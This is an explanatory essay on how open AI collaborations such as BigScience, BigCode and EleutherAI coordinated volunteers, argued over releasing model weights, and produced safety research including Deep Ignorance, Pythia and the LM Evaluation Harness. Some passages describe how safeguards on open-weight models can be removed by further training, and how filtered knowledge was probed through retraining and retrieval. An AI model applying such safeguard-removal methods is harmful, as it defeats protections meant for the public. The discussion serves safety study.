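More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience and got access to its chat channels. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the project's releases for 365 of them, or about 30%. Others may have contributed without leaving a trace, for example by giving good advice on a call or by joining a working group that split off into a separate project. A person who made one small correction also counts the same in this figure as an engineer who spent months on the training run.

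Published counts for BigScience differ mainly because they cover different people:

| Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 1,200 people | Everyone who registered |
| More than 1,000 people from 66 nations and 250 organisations | Contributors in a broad sense, including volunteers whose work left no trace |
| 365 people | Traced contributors |
| 308 people in 38 countries | Traced contributors shown on a map of where participants lived |

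The counts of 38 and 66 countries can therefore both be right. Linåker and colleagues took the larger number from another publication about BigScience, and it seems to cover nearly everyone who joined. The smaller one covers only people on the map, by country of residence rather than origin, but its accompanying list has only 29 countries and leaves out the United States, which had the largest group of participants. The date of a count also matters, because BigScience's own documents put its membership at about 260, nearly 600 and more than 900 at different times.

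A traced share of 30% compares well with participation in at least one other open community. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that develops the Bielik language models, has about 100 active members on its chat server and more than 3,500 passive ones. Phang and colleagues report that many people at EleutherAI never joined a project but still answered questions and suggested ideas.

Silent members require very little work from an organiser once they have a login, but nobody knows in advance which members will be silent. Akiki and colleagues attribute much of BigScience's difficulty with planning to the novelty of the approach and to not knowing how many people would want to join or what expertise they would have.

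### The BigScience survey

Twenty-four people answered BigScience's closing survey. They rated communication within their working groups very highly and communication between groups much lower, and most wanted more direction next time. Some disliked the dominance of English, and others said that people who joined late struggled to get oriented among so many channels and groups. Even so, almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out.

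The percentages mean very little because only 24 people replied, at most 2% of those who registered. Almost 70% of 24 is about 16 people. The respondents also chose to reply, so they were probably keener than average to take part in another project.

The complaint about communication between groups is more credible than the praise, because it came from people who generally liked the project and because it has a plausible cause. BigScience held most of its discussions in Hugging Face's Slack workspace, where participants joined as guests with access to their own working groups' channels. The organisers tried to compensate by encouraging people to join several groups, sending out a newsletter and holding six events for the whole project. But a volunteer who worked on privacy still wouldn't come across the evaluation groups' chat by chance. Most respondents said they mainly worked with other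 computer scientists, even though BigScience had worked hard to recruit lawyers, linguists and philosophers.

### Why more groups need more coordination

Suppose that every working group had to stay in touch with every other one. With n groups, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A project with n groups has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of groups. BigScience grew from ten groups to thirty, which raised the number of possible pairs from 45 to 435, almost tenfold.

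The figure of 435 pairs is an upper bound on the number of links between groups, and it doesn't measure how much work each link takes. Many of the pairs probably never exchanged a message. The people working on historical texts, for example, had little reason to talk to the engineers who were splitting the model across processors. Some links need only a short note every month, while others, such as those between the groups that chose the data and the groups that cleaned it, need constant attention.

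The chairs' regular call also replaced many direct links between groups. Thirty groups that all report to one central call need only thirty links. However, an hour-long call with one chair from each group would still take thirty person-hours, with much of that time spent on news that doesn't concern the listener's group. The call also relies on the chairs to pass on what matters to their groups. If they forget, communication can be excellent within groups but poor between them, which is the pattern the survey found.

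### BigCode's staff and volunteers

Hughes and colleagues report that BigCode had 675 participants as of 4 May 2023. The project counted 629 of them as members of the research community, and the others were probably guest experts invited to particular discussions. The participants used 48 Slack channels, of which 25 were for task forces, 7 for working groups, 3 for the steering committee and 13 for the whole community.

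Employees of ServiceNow and Hugging Face together spent as much time on BigCode as six people working full time. Hughes and colleagues found volunteers' time harder to estimate, but thought it at least matched the employees'.

That minimum is small per participant. Six people each working forty hours a week put in 240 hours. If 675 participants split another 240 hours equally, each would contribute about 21 minutes a week. The volunteers' share would be slightly higher, because the 675 include the two companies' staff.

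Nobody divides work that evenly. Six volunteers working full time could have supplied the whole minimum while everyone else did nothing. If BigCode had the same share of active participants as BigScience, about 200 people would have had to give a little over an hour a week each. The actual total may have been much higher, but a headcount is a poor measure of labour. A volunteer with only twenty-one minutes a week would spend all of it on coordination, because that is barely enough time to read the messages in a few busy channels.

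BigCode seems to have needed far fewer staff than BigScience, where 12 to 45 Hugging Face employees worked full time. This isn't a fair test of how the two projects were organised, because StarCoder was less than a tenth the size of BLOOM, BigCode covered a much narrower subject, and several of its organisers had already learned from BigScience's mistakes.

### Waiting for other people

BigScience's fixed training slot left its data groups too little time to do their tasks in the right order. A project can miss its date even when nearly every group is reliable. Suppose training can't start until five groups have finished, and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten groups it falls to 35%. These numbers are rough because real delays often coincide, for example around a conference deadline.

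Akiki and colleagues hope that future projects will work out earlier which outputs depend on which others. BigScience found this difficult partly because it wanted newcomers to influence its goals. It let participants start new working groups and change direction in response to feedback, and each change could disrupt a plan that others relied on. Linåker and colleagues found a similar problem in model development more generally, where developers have to scope their partnerships early because a partner who arrives late can change which experiments make sense and how much computing they need.

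Newcomers also have to catch up. EleutherAI made this easier by doing nearly all its work in public text channels that anyone could search, so people could read a project's history before asking for help. Phang and colleagues recall newcomers with little background in computer science who were leading research projects within weeks. They present these cases as anecdotes, and newcomers who gave up are harder to count. Phang and colleagues also admit that having few discussion channels could make the conversation chaotic, although it helped members notice one another's work.

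BigScience gave priority to written discussion, partly because its participants were in different time zones around the world. Its organisers still found live meetings very useful for anything nuanced, but these were difficult to arrange.

Aya, which had more than 3,000 contributors, often held the same meeting in four different time zones. This takes four times as much of the organisers' time. It also slows decisions, because people in the first session can't respond to an objection raised in the last unless the organisers go back to them. The project's language leads also preferred different platforms, including WhatsApp, so no single platform reached everyone. Aya needed speakers of 101 languages, though, and a single call at a convenient hour for its Canadian host would have excluded many of them.

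### Volunteers who drift away

EleutherAI struggled to keep volunteers committed. Phang and colleagues describe people who were enthusiastic at first but then gradually did less, delivered work very late or never delivered it. A volunteer who resigns is easier to deal with than one who goes quiet, because the organiser can reassign the task.

Paul Scotti, who helps run MedARC, an online community for medical AI research, warns in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that organisers can waste hours introducing newcomers who then disappear, and that teaching keen beginners can slow down the research. Lack of resources can also slow a project. An early MedARC project made rapid progress while Stability AI supplied shared computing, but it slowed dramatically when that support stopped and the volunteers had to go back to their own machines.

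Most of these volunteers were unpaid, though pay would give them a reason to stay. Masakhane's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that projects should avoid "extractive relationships", in which an organisation benefits from a community's work and gives little back. The interviewee explained that other people had collected African datasets that universities on the continent then couldn't afford. The interviewee recommended compensating contributors fairly and asking them how they would like to be paid or recognised.

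The argument for fair compensation is partly moral and partly practical. Unpaid work favours people with spare time and a secure income. If a project needs speakers of a neglected language, the best-qualified people may not be able to afford to help. Paying contributors also makes it more reasonable to expect them to meet deadlines.

However, paying contributors also creates coordination work. Someone has to agree rates in different countries, sign contracts and check the work, and BigScience had no legal entity that could do this. Paying for some tasks and not others may also annoy those still working for free.

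Giving contributors credit costs a project almost nothing. Scotti would make anyone who contributes meaningfully a co-author, even if their code explores an idea that never makes it into the paper. Co-authorship can be worth a lot to a student who wants a career in machine learning, but it's worth much less to a translator whose employer doesn't know the conference.

### Evidence from university research

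Ordinary university projects offer better quantitative evidence. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) studied 491 research collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Cummings and Kiesler compared the number of universities in each project with how its members coordinated and with outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students.

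Projects that coordinated more tended to achieve more. Dividing responsibility and passing knowledge between investigators seemed to matter most. But projects with more universities coordinated less and had fewer successful outcomes. Cummings and Kiesler used mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor accounts for the link between two others, and found that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities did worse.

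Coordination costs are harder to measure than they first appear. If BigScience had logged every hour spent in meetings, a high total might have looked like waste. In the university projects, the greater danger was that people found coordination too difficult and did too little of it. The cost was then missing results, which a timesheet would not record.

The study can't prove that adding universities causes a project to fail. The researchers didn't assign partners at random, so projects with many universities may, for example, attempt harder problems. The projects had grants and named investigators, so the finding is probably more relevant to a consortium such as OpenGPT-X than to EleutherAI, whose chat server anyone can join.

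A later study, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began with those five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but size was riskier for groups whose members came from a wider range of fields or institutions. The researchers had expected this because very different members may identify less with their group, and a large group already needs more effort to motivate people and organise their tasks.

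In a 2015 report, the US National Research Council identified seven features that make coordination difficult, which COSSA's *NRC Report Offers Guidance on Team Science* summarises. BigScience clearly had at least six: diverse members, a need to combine knowledge from different fields, large size, changing goals and membership, geographic distance, and tasks that depended on one another. The seventh is a conflict between a team's goals and those of other teams.

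Distance between people and differences between institutions are separate problems. Cummings's 2010 slides, *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, cite earlier studies that link distance to fewer informal conversations, more delays and more misunderstandings. They also list institutional differences that might raise coordination costs, including rules on ethics review, patents, overheads and promotion, and whether a university teaches in semesters or quarters. Cummings described this part as work in progress, so these are hypotheses, but several fit the open model projects. Even two researchers in the same city can lose weeks if one employer's lawyers have to approve the work and the other's don't, and video calls would not prevent that delay.

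Even minor rules can hinder collaboration. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) mentions scientists' complaints ranging from the difficulty of including an outside colleague in a messaging system to the bureaucracy of sending money or data to collaborators. The report also concedes that research specifically on science teams is limited. These teams vary from two people to enormous international collaborations, so advice that suits one may not suit another.

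### What made coordination cheaper

BigScience had two technical programme managers, one full-time and one part-time, both from Hugging Face. Akiki and colleagues say that planning would have been even harder without them, and strongly recommend that future projects put significant resources into such roles early. Masakhane reached a similar conclusion and hired a community manager, because the volunteers who managed its community and mentoring kept moving on as their jobs and lives changed.

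Nobody has compared otherwise similar open projects with and without these managers, so the evidence for them consists mostly of their colleagues' opinions. The university studies give some support, because a manager can do much of what helped there, such as making clear who is responsible for what. One and a half managers also cost little compared with a training run that uses a million GPU hours.

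Projects can also choose tasks that need less coordination. Linåker and colleagues call work modular if people can contribute without depending much on the rest of the system. SpeakLeash's members, for example, gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text. A volunteer's responses are still useful if they stop after ten, but if an engineer leaves halfway through writing the code that spreads training across hundreds of processors, somebody else may have to start again. Model design and data pipelines are hard to split up, while software and evaluation tools are easier to divide.

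ServiceNow had already spent months collecting code before most volunteers joined BigCode, so they did not have to wait for that step. Training SantaCoder before StarCoder also let people learn how their work fitted together when mistakes would waste less compute. SantaCoder took about 14,000 GPU hours to train, less than a twentieth of what the main StarCoder model needed.

A small core team also helps. BigCode's steering committee had two leaders and a core team of six, later nine, for a community of 675. Scotti advises organisers to give urgent tasks to the most dependable people, often the project's leader, and to start newcomers on small tasks that won't hold anyone up. For important tasks, Scotti also suggests having two volunteers do the same work. If each has a 60% chance of finishing, and their chances are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will finish. This doubles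 the labour required, which is easier to accept when the workers are unpaid volunteers.

These methods speed up a project by asking less of most participants, but newcomers who get only minor tasks have little influence over the model. BigScience's founders wanted participants to have more. Scotti also tells leaders not to mentor volunteers through every step. For Masakhane, though, mentoring is one of the reasons for having a project, and several people it trained have gone on to graduate study abroad. Cummings and Kiesler counted student training as a project result rather than overhead. A project that only needs a working model by a certain date has much less reason to spend time on mentoring.

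## Deciding what to publish

An open project has to decide who can see its work in progress and which finished models, datasets and findings to release. Working in public makes coordination easier, but it also lets people who want to misuse a model follow the work.

### Working in public

EleutherAI kept only its moderation and administration channels private. In the public channels, members shared failed experiments and half-tested guesses that a conventional lab would rarely publish. Phang and colleagues found the failures particularly valuable, and researchers elsewhere with similar problems joined in to offer advice.

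This openness left EleutherAI with little control over dangerous information. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing some research does more harm than good. EleutherAI considered such risks seriously before releasing a major model or dataset, but they admit that it couldn't scrutinise every discussion in the same way. It relied on members to share information responsibly. But a message on a public server is public as soon as someone posts it, so a newcomer who has never thought about the risks could share dangerous information before anyone else has assessed it.

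Other people could also take EleutherAI's ideas and publish them first without giving credit, which researchers call scooping. A company with more processors might finish the experiments sooner. EleutherAI wrote up some findings on its blog and cited its members' tweets in papers to show who had an idea first. Phang and colleagues say this wasn't always enough, but they consider scooping an acceptable risk of working in public. A hobbyist can accept that risk more easily than a doctoral student who needs publications. Unlike a leaked dangerous idea, which can hurt anyone, scooping mostly hurts the researcher, because a useful safety finding still reaches the people who need it.

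BigScience and LAION were less open while they worked. BigScience's workspace was invitation-only, but more than a thousand people had access, too many to keep a secret reliably. LAION had a public server but used private threads heavily and did much of its research on a second, private server. It still released LAION-5B with links to child abuse images. A closed workspace gives people time to find problems before publication, but this only helps if someone looks for them.

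### EleutherAI's case for releasing large models

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, written while the group was still trying to replicate GPT-3, argues that important safety research requires direct access to a large model. Some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only at large sizes. EleutherAI suspected that the first truly dangerous systems might be larger versions of the same design, and wanted researchers to study that design early. Since GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, the group was confident that models of its size wouldn't either.

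EleutherAI also thought it was too late for secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had shown that anyone with enough money could build such a model by enlarging a known design, and EleutherAI listed six other large models that organisations had already announced. It believed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out. It also did not expect withholding models to protect public debate, which troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already damaging.

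Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) repeated much of this case in *GPT-NeoX-20B* when they released their 20-billion-parameter model. They added that people who opposed release usually wanted to keep using large models themselves. They also argued that governments and companies were far more likely than a random individual to do harm on a large scale.

They did not argue for releasing every model, writing that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". EleutherAI had already said that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do.

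### Did researchers need the weights?

In 2022, people could pay to use GPT-3, but they couldn't examine its training data or its weights, which much interpretability research requires. Black and colleagues cite seven works that depended on earlier public model releases to study the limits and ethics of language models. Biderman later told the US Senate that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on its capabilities, limitations and biases.

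However, researchers' need for a model doesn't by itself justify giving it to everyone. A company could have given vetted researchers access to its weights, which would have allowed much of the same work with less risk of misuse. The best objection is that researchers chosen by the company wouldn't be very independent critics. Vetting would probably also have excluded many of the hobbyists who made EleutherAI productive.

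Safety researchers have a narrower need for new open models in 2026. Lambert lists fully open models from several developers, including three generations of OLMo, along with many open-weight models that researchers use. Researchers can therefore study an ordinary large model without waiting for a new one. Outsiders still lack access to the weights of the strongest closed models, but a non-profit can't release those weights because it doesn't have them. A new open model now helps safety research most if it comes with something scarce, such as its full training data or a second model that differs from it in only one respect.

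### Did similar models already exist?

Larger models existed, but mostly inside companies. GPT-NeoX-20B was, as far as Black and colleagues knew, the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, so it offered something new to people who couldn't train their own. Companies with bigger models probably learned very little from it, but that doesn't show what a spammer without a research team could do with it. EleutherAI replied that a small number of dangerous actors would do nearly all the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. It gave no data for this argument or for its 99% estimate.

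EleutherAI also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, almost anyone could. Even with generous donors, the volunteers built a model only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. But larger public models soon followed, with Meta's OPT in May 2022 and BLOOM in July, so EleutherAI's release probably made such models available only a few months sooner.

In 2026 a similar model nearly always exists, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. But EleutherAI's argument also relied on the existing model being fairly harmless. Leading models can now exploit flaws in real software, so it is much less reassuring that another company already has one.

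This can change quickly, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on tests that the British AISI and its American counterpart ran before Moonshot released K3's weights in July. British testers found K3's cyber capabilities far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

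Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot tested several models on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
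| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's reasoning is close to EleutherAI's, and by that standard the release added little, because DeepSeek's model was already stronger at this task. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier. A rule against exceeding the strongest free model works only if every developer follows it, because one developer that ignores it raises the limit for all the others.

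### Release is permanent

No licence lets a developer recall a model that people have downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* points out that removing a model's safeguards takes little skill or money. Thousands of models without safeguards are already on Hugging Face.

Developers have a reason to wait before releasing a model, because they can still release it later but can't undo a release. Waiting holds up researchers who need the model, and there is no agreed way to weigh that delay against the risk. The Centre for Future Generations notes that developers decide alone, without shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when it is unclear how to release a model safely.

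Open release can also intensify competition. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) explains that publishing the weights could spread K3 to other companies' machines and help Moonshot compete with American developers. EleutherAI had no product to promote, and Black and colleagues expected their model to contribute little to capabilities research, but they accepted that releases could speed up that research.

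Many companies still favour releasing open weights. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter Microsoft (2026) published in July, compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is partly right, since outsiders can find faults in both. But most people want the update that fixes a software fault, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to switch to a safer one.

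Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies among the letter's supporters and finds most AI safety organisations neutral. The essay is also neutral, arguing that closed models' lead of about six months gives society time to prepare, and that governments will ban open weights after the first serious attack. The lead is useful if people use it to fix vulnerable software. A ban would come too late for models people had already downloaded.

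### Did EleutherAI's founders change their minds?

Connor Leahy's career suggests a change of mind about publishing. Conjecture, which Leahy left EleutherAI to run, keeps its research private by default and decides case by case what to publish. Leahy explained that alignment research can accidentally make models more capable, and that nobody at Conjecture should lose standing for wanting to keep a result secret. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists Leahy as its US executive director, focused on policy against the threat from superintelligent AI.

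However, Leahy denied that Conjecture's policy was a reversal. Leahy said EleutherAI had only ever favoured releasing particular models for particular reasons, and had even withheld two discoveries that made models more capable. One was an early version of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. EleutherAI later published that idea. Leahy conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake but didn't think it was, partly because other researchers had used the model for interpretability. Leahy said this in Conjecture's early days and may view the release of today's much stronger models differently.

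EleutherAI still objects to leaving decisions about AI to a handful of companies, but its research now includes safeguards that are meant to keep working when anyone can alter a model's weights.

### Deep Ignorance

Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training, but anyone who has the model's weights can remove those safeguards with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tests whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better.

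Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the text and the others on text without biology documents that might also help someone do harm. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used a small model to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have dropped late in training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

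To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge but did no better than chance on a harder version of the biology test that didn't let them compare the answers.

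The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Ordinary users can also damage safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid the other safeguards the team tested, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

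O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very many, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the biology test belongs to a set of tests and texts that cost more than $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics helped with this, but nothing they tested held up when the model was both retrained and given documents containing such information.

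The models were also small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The test measured a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies, since other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Hacking may also be hard to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming. That could be why Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score by less than ten points.

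*Deep Ignorance* released its code and models, including the one trained on unfiltered data, but withheld the text its filters had removed. The models were weaker than ones people could already download, but the removed text would have given anyone a ready-sorted collection of sensitive material.

### What to share and what to restrict

Other safety researchers could make the same division by asking whether readers need the sensitive part to understand and use a finding, which they usually don't. Researchers can publish ways to filter data, tests for deceptive behaviour, interpretability tools and general evidence that a safeguard fails. These help many developers but are of little use to attackers, and outsiders can correct mistakes only if they can see them. Negative results are worth publishing too. *Deep Ignorance* reported that teaching models false biology worked no better than filtering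 alone, which may keep another group from repeating the experiment.

Projects should restrict access to collections of dangerous text, working attacks on systems still in use, and detailed results showing where a model would be most useful for harm. Researchers already have to apply for the texts that accompany the biology test. If an attack targets a closed model, the restrictions can end once the developer fixes the weakness. For an open-weight model, they may have to last much longer because old copies stay in circulation.

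Weights are the hardest case because people can use them for almost anything. EleutherAI's argument still works for a model that is no more capable than one that is already available to download and has proved fairly harmless. A more capable model should go to outside testers before release, with enough time to act on what they find. Forkast dates the British and American assessment of K3 to 23 July 2026, only four days before the weights came out.

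Restricted access gives power to whoever grants it, and a company could call a result dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. Rival companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. It would help to publish the general conclusion of any restricted study and let someone outside the company decide who sees the rest.

A project has to make most of these decisions before anyone posts the finding. EleutherAI could keep working in public by default and still have a private channel where members can ask about a result that worries them. If the result turns out to be harmless, they can post it a week later.

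## Safety research that came out of the projects

Some open projects studied safety themselves, as EleutherAI did in *Deep Ignorance*. More often, they released models, data and software that other people used in safety studies.

### Signs that safety was a low priority

Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers at 14 open projects and report that responsible AI practices and safety were "largely absent" from the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. They call this striking because open models were catching up with closed ones and governments were paying more attention to AI safety.

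Safety may be missing from the interviews because none of the three research questions was about it. The researchers wanted to know where people collaborate, why they take part and how they govern their projects. Safety's absence from the interviews also doesn't mean it was absent from the work, since EleutherAI, one of the 14 projects, had been interested in alignment from the start. But the developers could have mentioned safety when they explained their motives, and probably would have if it had been a main reason for joining.

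In 2022, EleutherAI claimed that BigScience and LAION gave technical alignment little or no attention. The claim may be biased, because EleutherAI was describing its peers while explaining what made itself special. It is still believable, at least for BigScience, whose charter left out alignment.

EleutherAI was the open project most committed to alignment, but two years after it began, its own record on the subject was fairly thin, with more discussion than experiments. Phang and colleagues could point to a series of blog posts about alignment, a reading group with its own curriculum, and CarperAI, a new lab within EleutherAI that worked on training models from people's feedback. The group had not yet published its interpretability research.

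### Pythia

Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is probably EleutherAI's most useful contribution to safety research. It is a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on The Pile and another on a copy of The Pile without near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, every model trained on the same text in the same order.

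EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints of each model, or copies of its weights saved at different points in training. It saved one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one after every 1,000 steps. Other public model families had far fewer checkpoints, and some of Meta's OPT models had only two.

If a Pythia model repeats somebody's private email address, a researcher can find each batch of training text that contained the address, load the checkpoints from just before and just after, and see when the model began to repeat it. The researcher can then do the same with the other seven sizes. All eight trained on the same text in the same order, so any difference between them must come from the models or their settings, not the data. With a closed model, the researcher can do little more than send it prompts. If only the weights are public, the researcher can also examine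 the finished network, but can't check how often the address appeared in the training data.

Researchers can also rerun part of a model's training with altered data. Biderman and colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most of the masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less bias on a test of gender bias. The original run served as the control, so the researchers could attribute the improvement to the changed pronouns. The experiment requires the training data, the code and a checkpoint from before the change, so nobody outside a company could run it on that company's closed model.

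EleutherAI used the same basic design for Pythia models of every size so that they could be compared, even where it expected this to make the small models worse. To the team's surprise, Pythia performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. A company that sells access to its models would have had less reason to risk worse performance.

### Predicting what a model will memorise

One of the first studies to use Pythia dealt with privacy. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict, before paying to train a large model, which passages it would memorise. If so, the developer could remove a dangerous passage or stop the training run early.

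The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and let it continue, always choosing the token it considered most likely. They then compared the next 32 tokens with the original text, position by position:

memorisation score = number of matching tokens ÷ 32

A passage counted as memorised only if the score was 1. If a model got 31 of the 32 tokens right, the passage did not count, even if the model had revealed most of someone's address.

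They then treated each smaller model as a forecast of what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. Here, precision is the share of the small model's memorised passages that the large model also memorised, and recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model had caught:

| Model used as the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 95.6% | 19.7% |
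| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If the smallest model memorised a passage, the largest almost always did too. But at these rates, if the largest model memorised 1,000 passages containing private information, a developer using the smallest model to predict them would find only about 197. Recall matters more than precision here, as it did for BigCode's privacy detector, because a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute.

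Better forecasts cost much more. The researchers estimated the computing needed for training with a standard formula:

computing = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text therefore takes about 58% as much computing as training the 12-billion-parameter one, and it still misses a fifth of the passages the larger model memorises. Using checkpoints from partway through the larger model's own training gave similar results. A checkpoint about 16% of the way through identified half of what the finished model would memorise. Identifying 92% took about 86% of the training run, by which time the developer has spent most of the money.

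This result was mostly negative but useful, because it means that a developer who finds no leaks in a small model can't assume the large one will be safe. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting the most sensitive text near the start of a trial run, so that even a short run includes it. They could recommend this because the original Pythia experiments had found that a passage's position in the training data doesn't affect whether a model memorises it.

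The study also shows some benefits of working in public. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code, and the researchers corrected both the numbers and their conclusions. They had shared early drafts on EleutherAI's public server, and they thank three people for pointing out errors and questioning assumptions, though they don't say who found this error.

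Researchers outside the original team have since used the same checkpoints. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) chose Pythia for its main experiments because training such models from scratch would have cost too much. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) re-examined one of the first Pythia findings on the same models, three years after their release. It looked at individual tokens and found that much of the memorisation happens in the first 20,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. The stricter test detects memorisation later because it counts a passage only once the model can reproduce all of it. The 2026 study found that memorisation is predictable much earlier in training than the strict test suggests, which makes the 2023 result look less discouraging.

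### A shared way to run tests

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness isn't safety research in itself, but safety researchers need reliable tests. People often run what is supposed to be the same test in different ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces many of these differences to the difficulty of recognising a correct answer, which a model can express in countless ways. The best software for judging whether two answers mean the same thing is another language model, which may be wrong.

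Many tests avoid this by using multiple-choice questions, but that leaves other choices open. The tester can show the model only the question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each possible answer. Or the tester can list the answers as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the letters. This seems like a minor detail, but it had a huge effect on scores for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options:

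| Model | Comparing the answers' text | Comparing the letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |

EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B looks almost useless when it has to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, since it scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. Biderman and colleagues found that it was failing to follow the format. If everyone had used letters from the beginning, they write, EleutherAI might have concluded that The Pile was a bad dataset and wasted a lot of work trying to fix it. A safety test could mislead people in the same way, because a model might seem to know nothing about making a weapon only because it can't handle the format of the questions.

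The Harness deals with this by putting the details of each test, including the exact wording of the prompt, in a configuration file. A user chooses a model and a test, and the software runs the questions, calculates the score and estimates its margin of error. It can also save every answer for others to inspect. Another researcher can repeat the test using the configuration file and the software's version number. Someone who prefers a different prompt can change a line of the file, and others can see the change.

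Evaluation is modular work, so it suits a scattered community better than training does. Someone can add a Swahili test a year after the others without delaying anyone, and if two groups disagree about the best prompt, the Harness can include both prompts. Sharing tests also avoids repeated work, because even one bias test can take many hours to set up properly, and a small team may not have time to check dozens of them.

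The Harness's default settings generally follow whatever the people who train large models agree on. Biderman and colleagues explain that these developers are hard to influence and that many don't let outsiders test their models, so anyone who wants comparable results has to copy their methods. This is practical, but it gives developers a lot of influence over how their own models are evaluated.

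Even with standard software, many companies' services don't reveal the probabilities that these tests need, and running a full set of tests through a paid service is expensive. Some developers also tailor their models to well-known tests. For example, some trained their models to match the question format of a popular leaderboard that used the Harness, which raised their scores without making the models any better at the underlying task.

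### How BigScience tested BLOOM

BigScience members also improved the Harness by building tools to run the same task with many differently worded prompts and report the whole range of scores. A model that scores 70% with one prompt and 40% with another is less dependable than one that scores 55% with both, although their averages are the same. Most BigScience papers used this method, and EleutherAI later built it into the main version of the Harness, where it remained after BigScience ended.

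BigScience's work on bias was more limited. Its main paper on BLOOM describes a test with pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. In both English and French, BLOOM favoured the more stereotyped sentence only about half the time, which is close to what an unbiased model would do. But English and French are among the best studied of BLOOM's 46 natural languages, so the result is weak evidence about stereotypes in languages such as Yoruba or Bengali.

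BLOOM's good score may not be a reliable measure of its bias in English either. Biderman and colleagues doubt that sentence-pair tests can predict how a model will behave in realistic use. They cite research on safety-trained models that looked less biased on standard tests but still amplified biases in high-risk settings such as medicine. BigScience deserves credit for testing more than English, but the score is weak evidence that BLOOM was safe to use.

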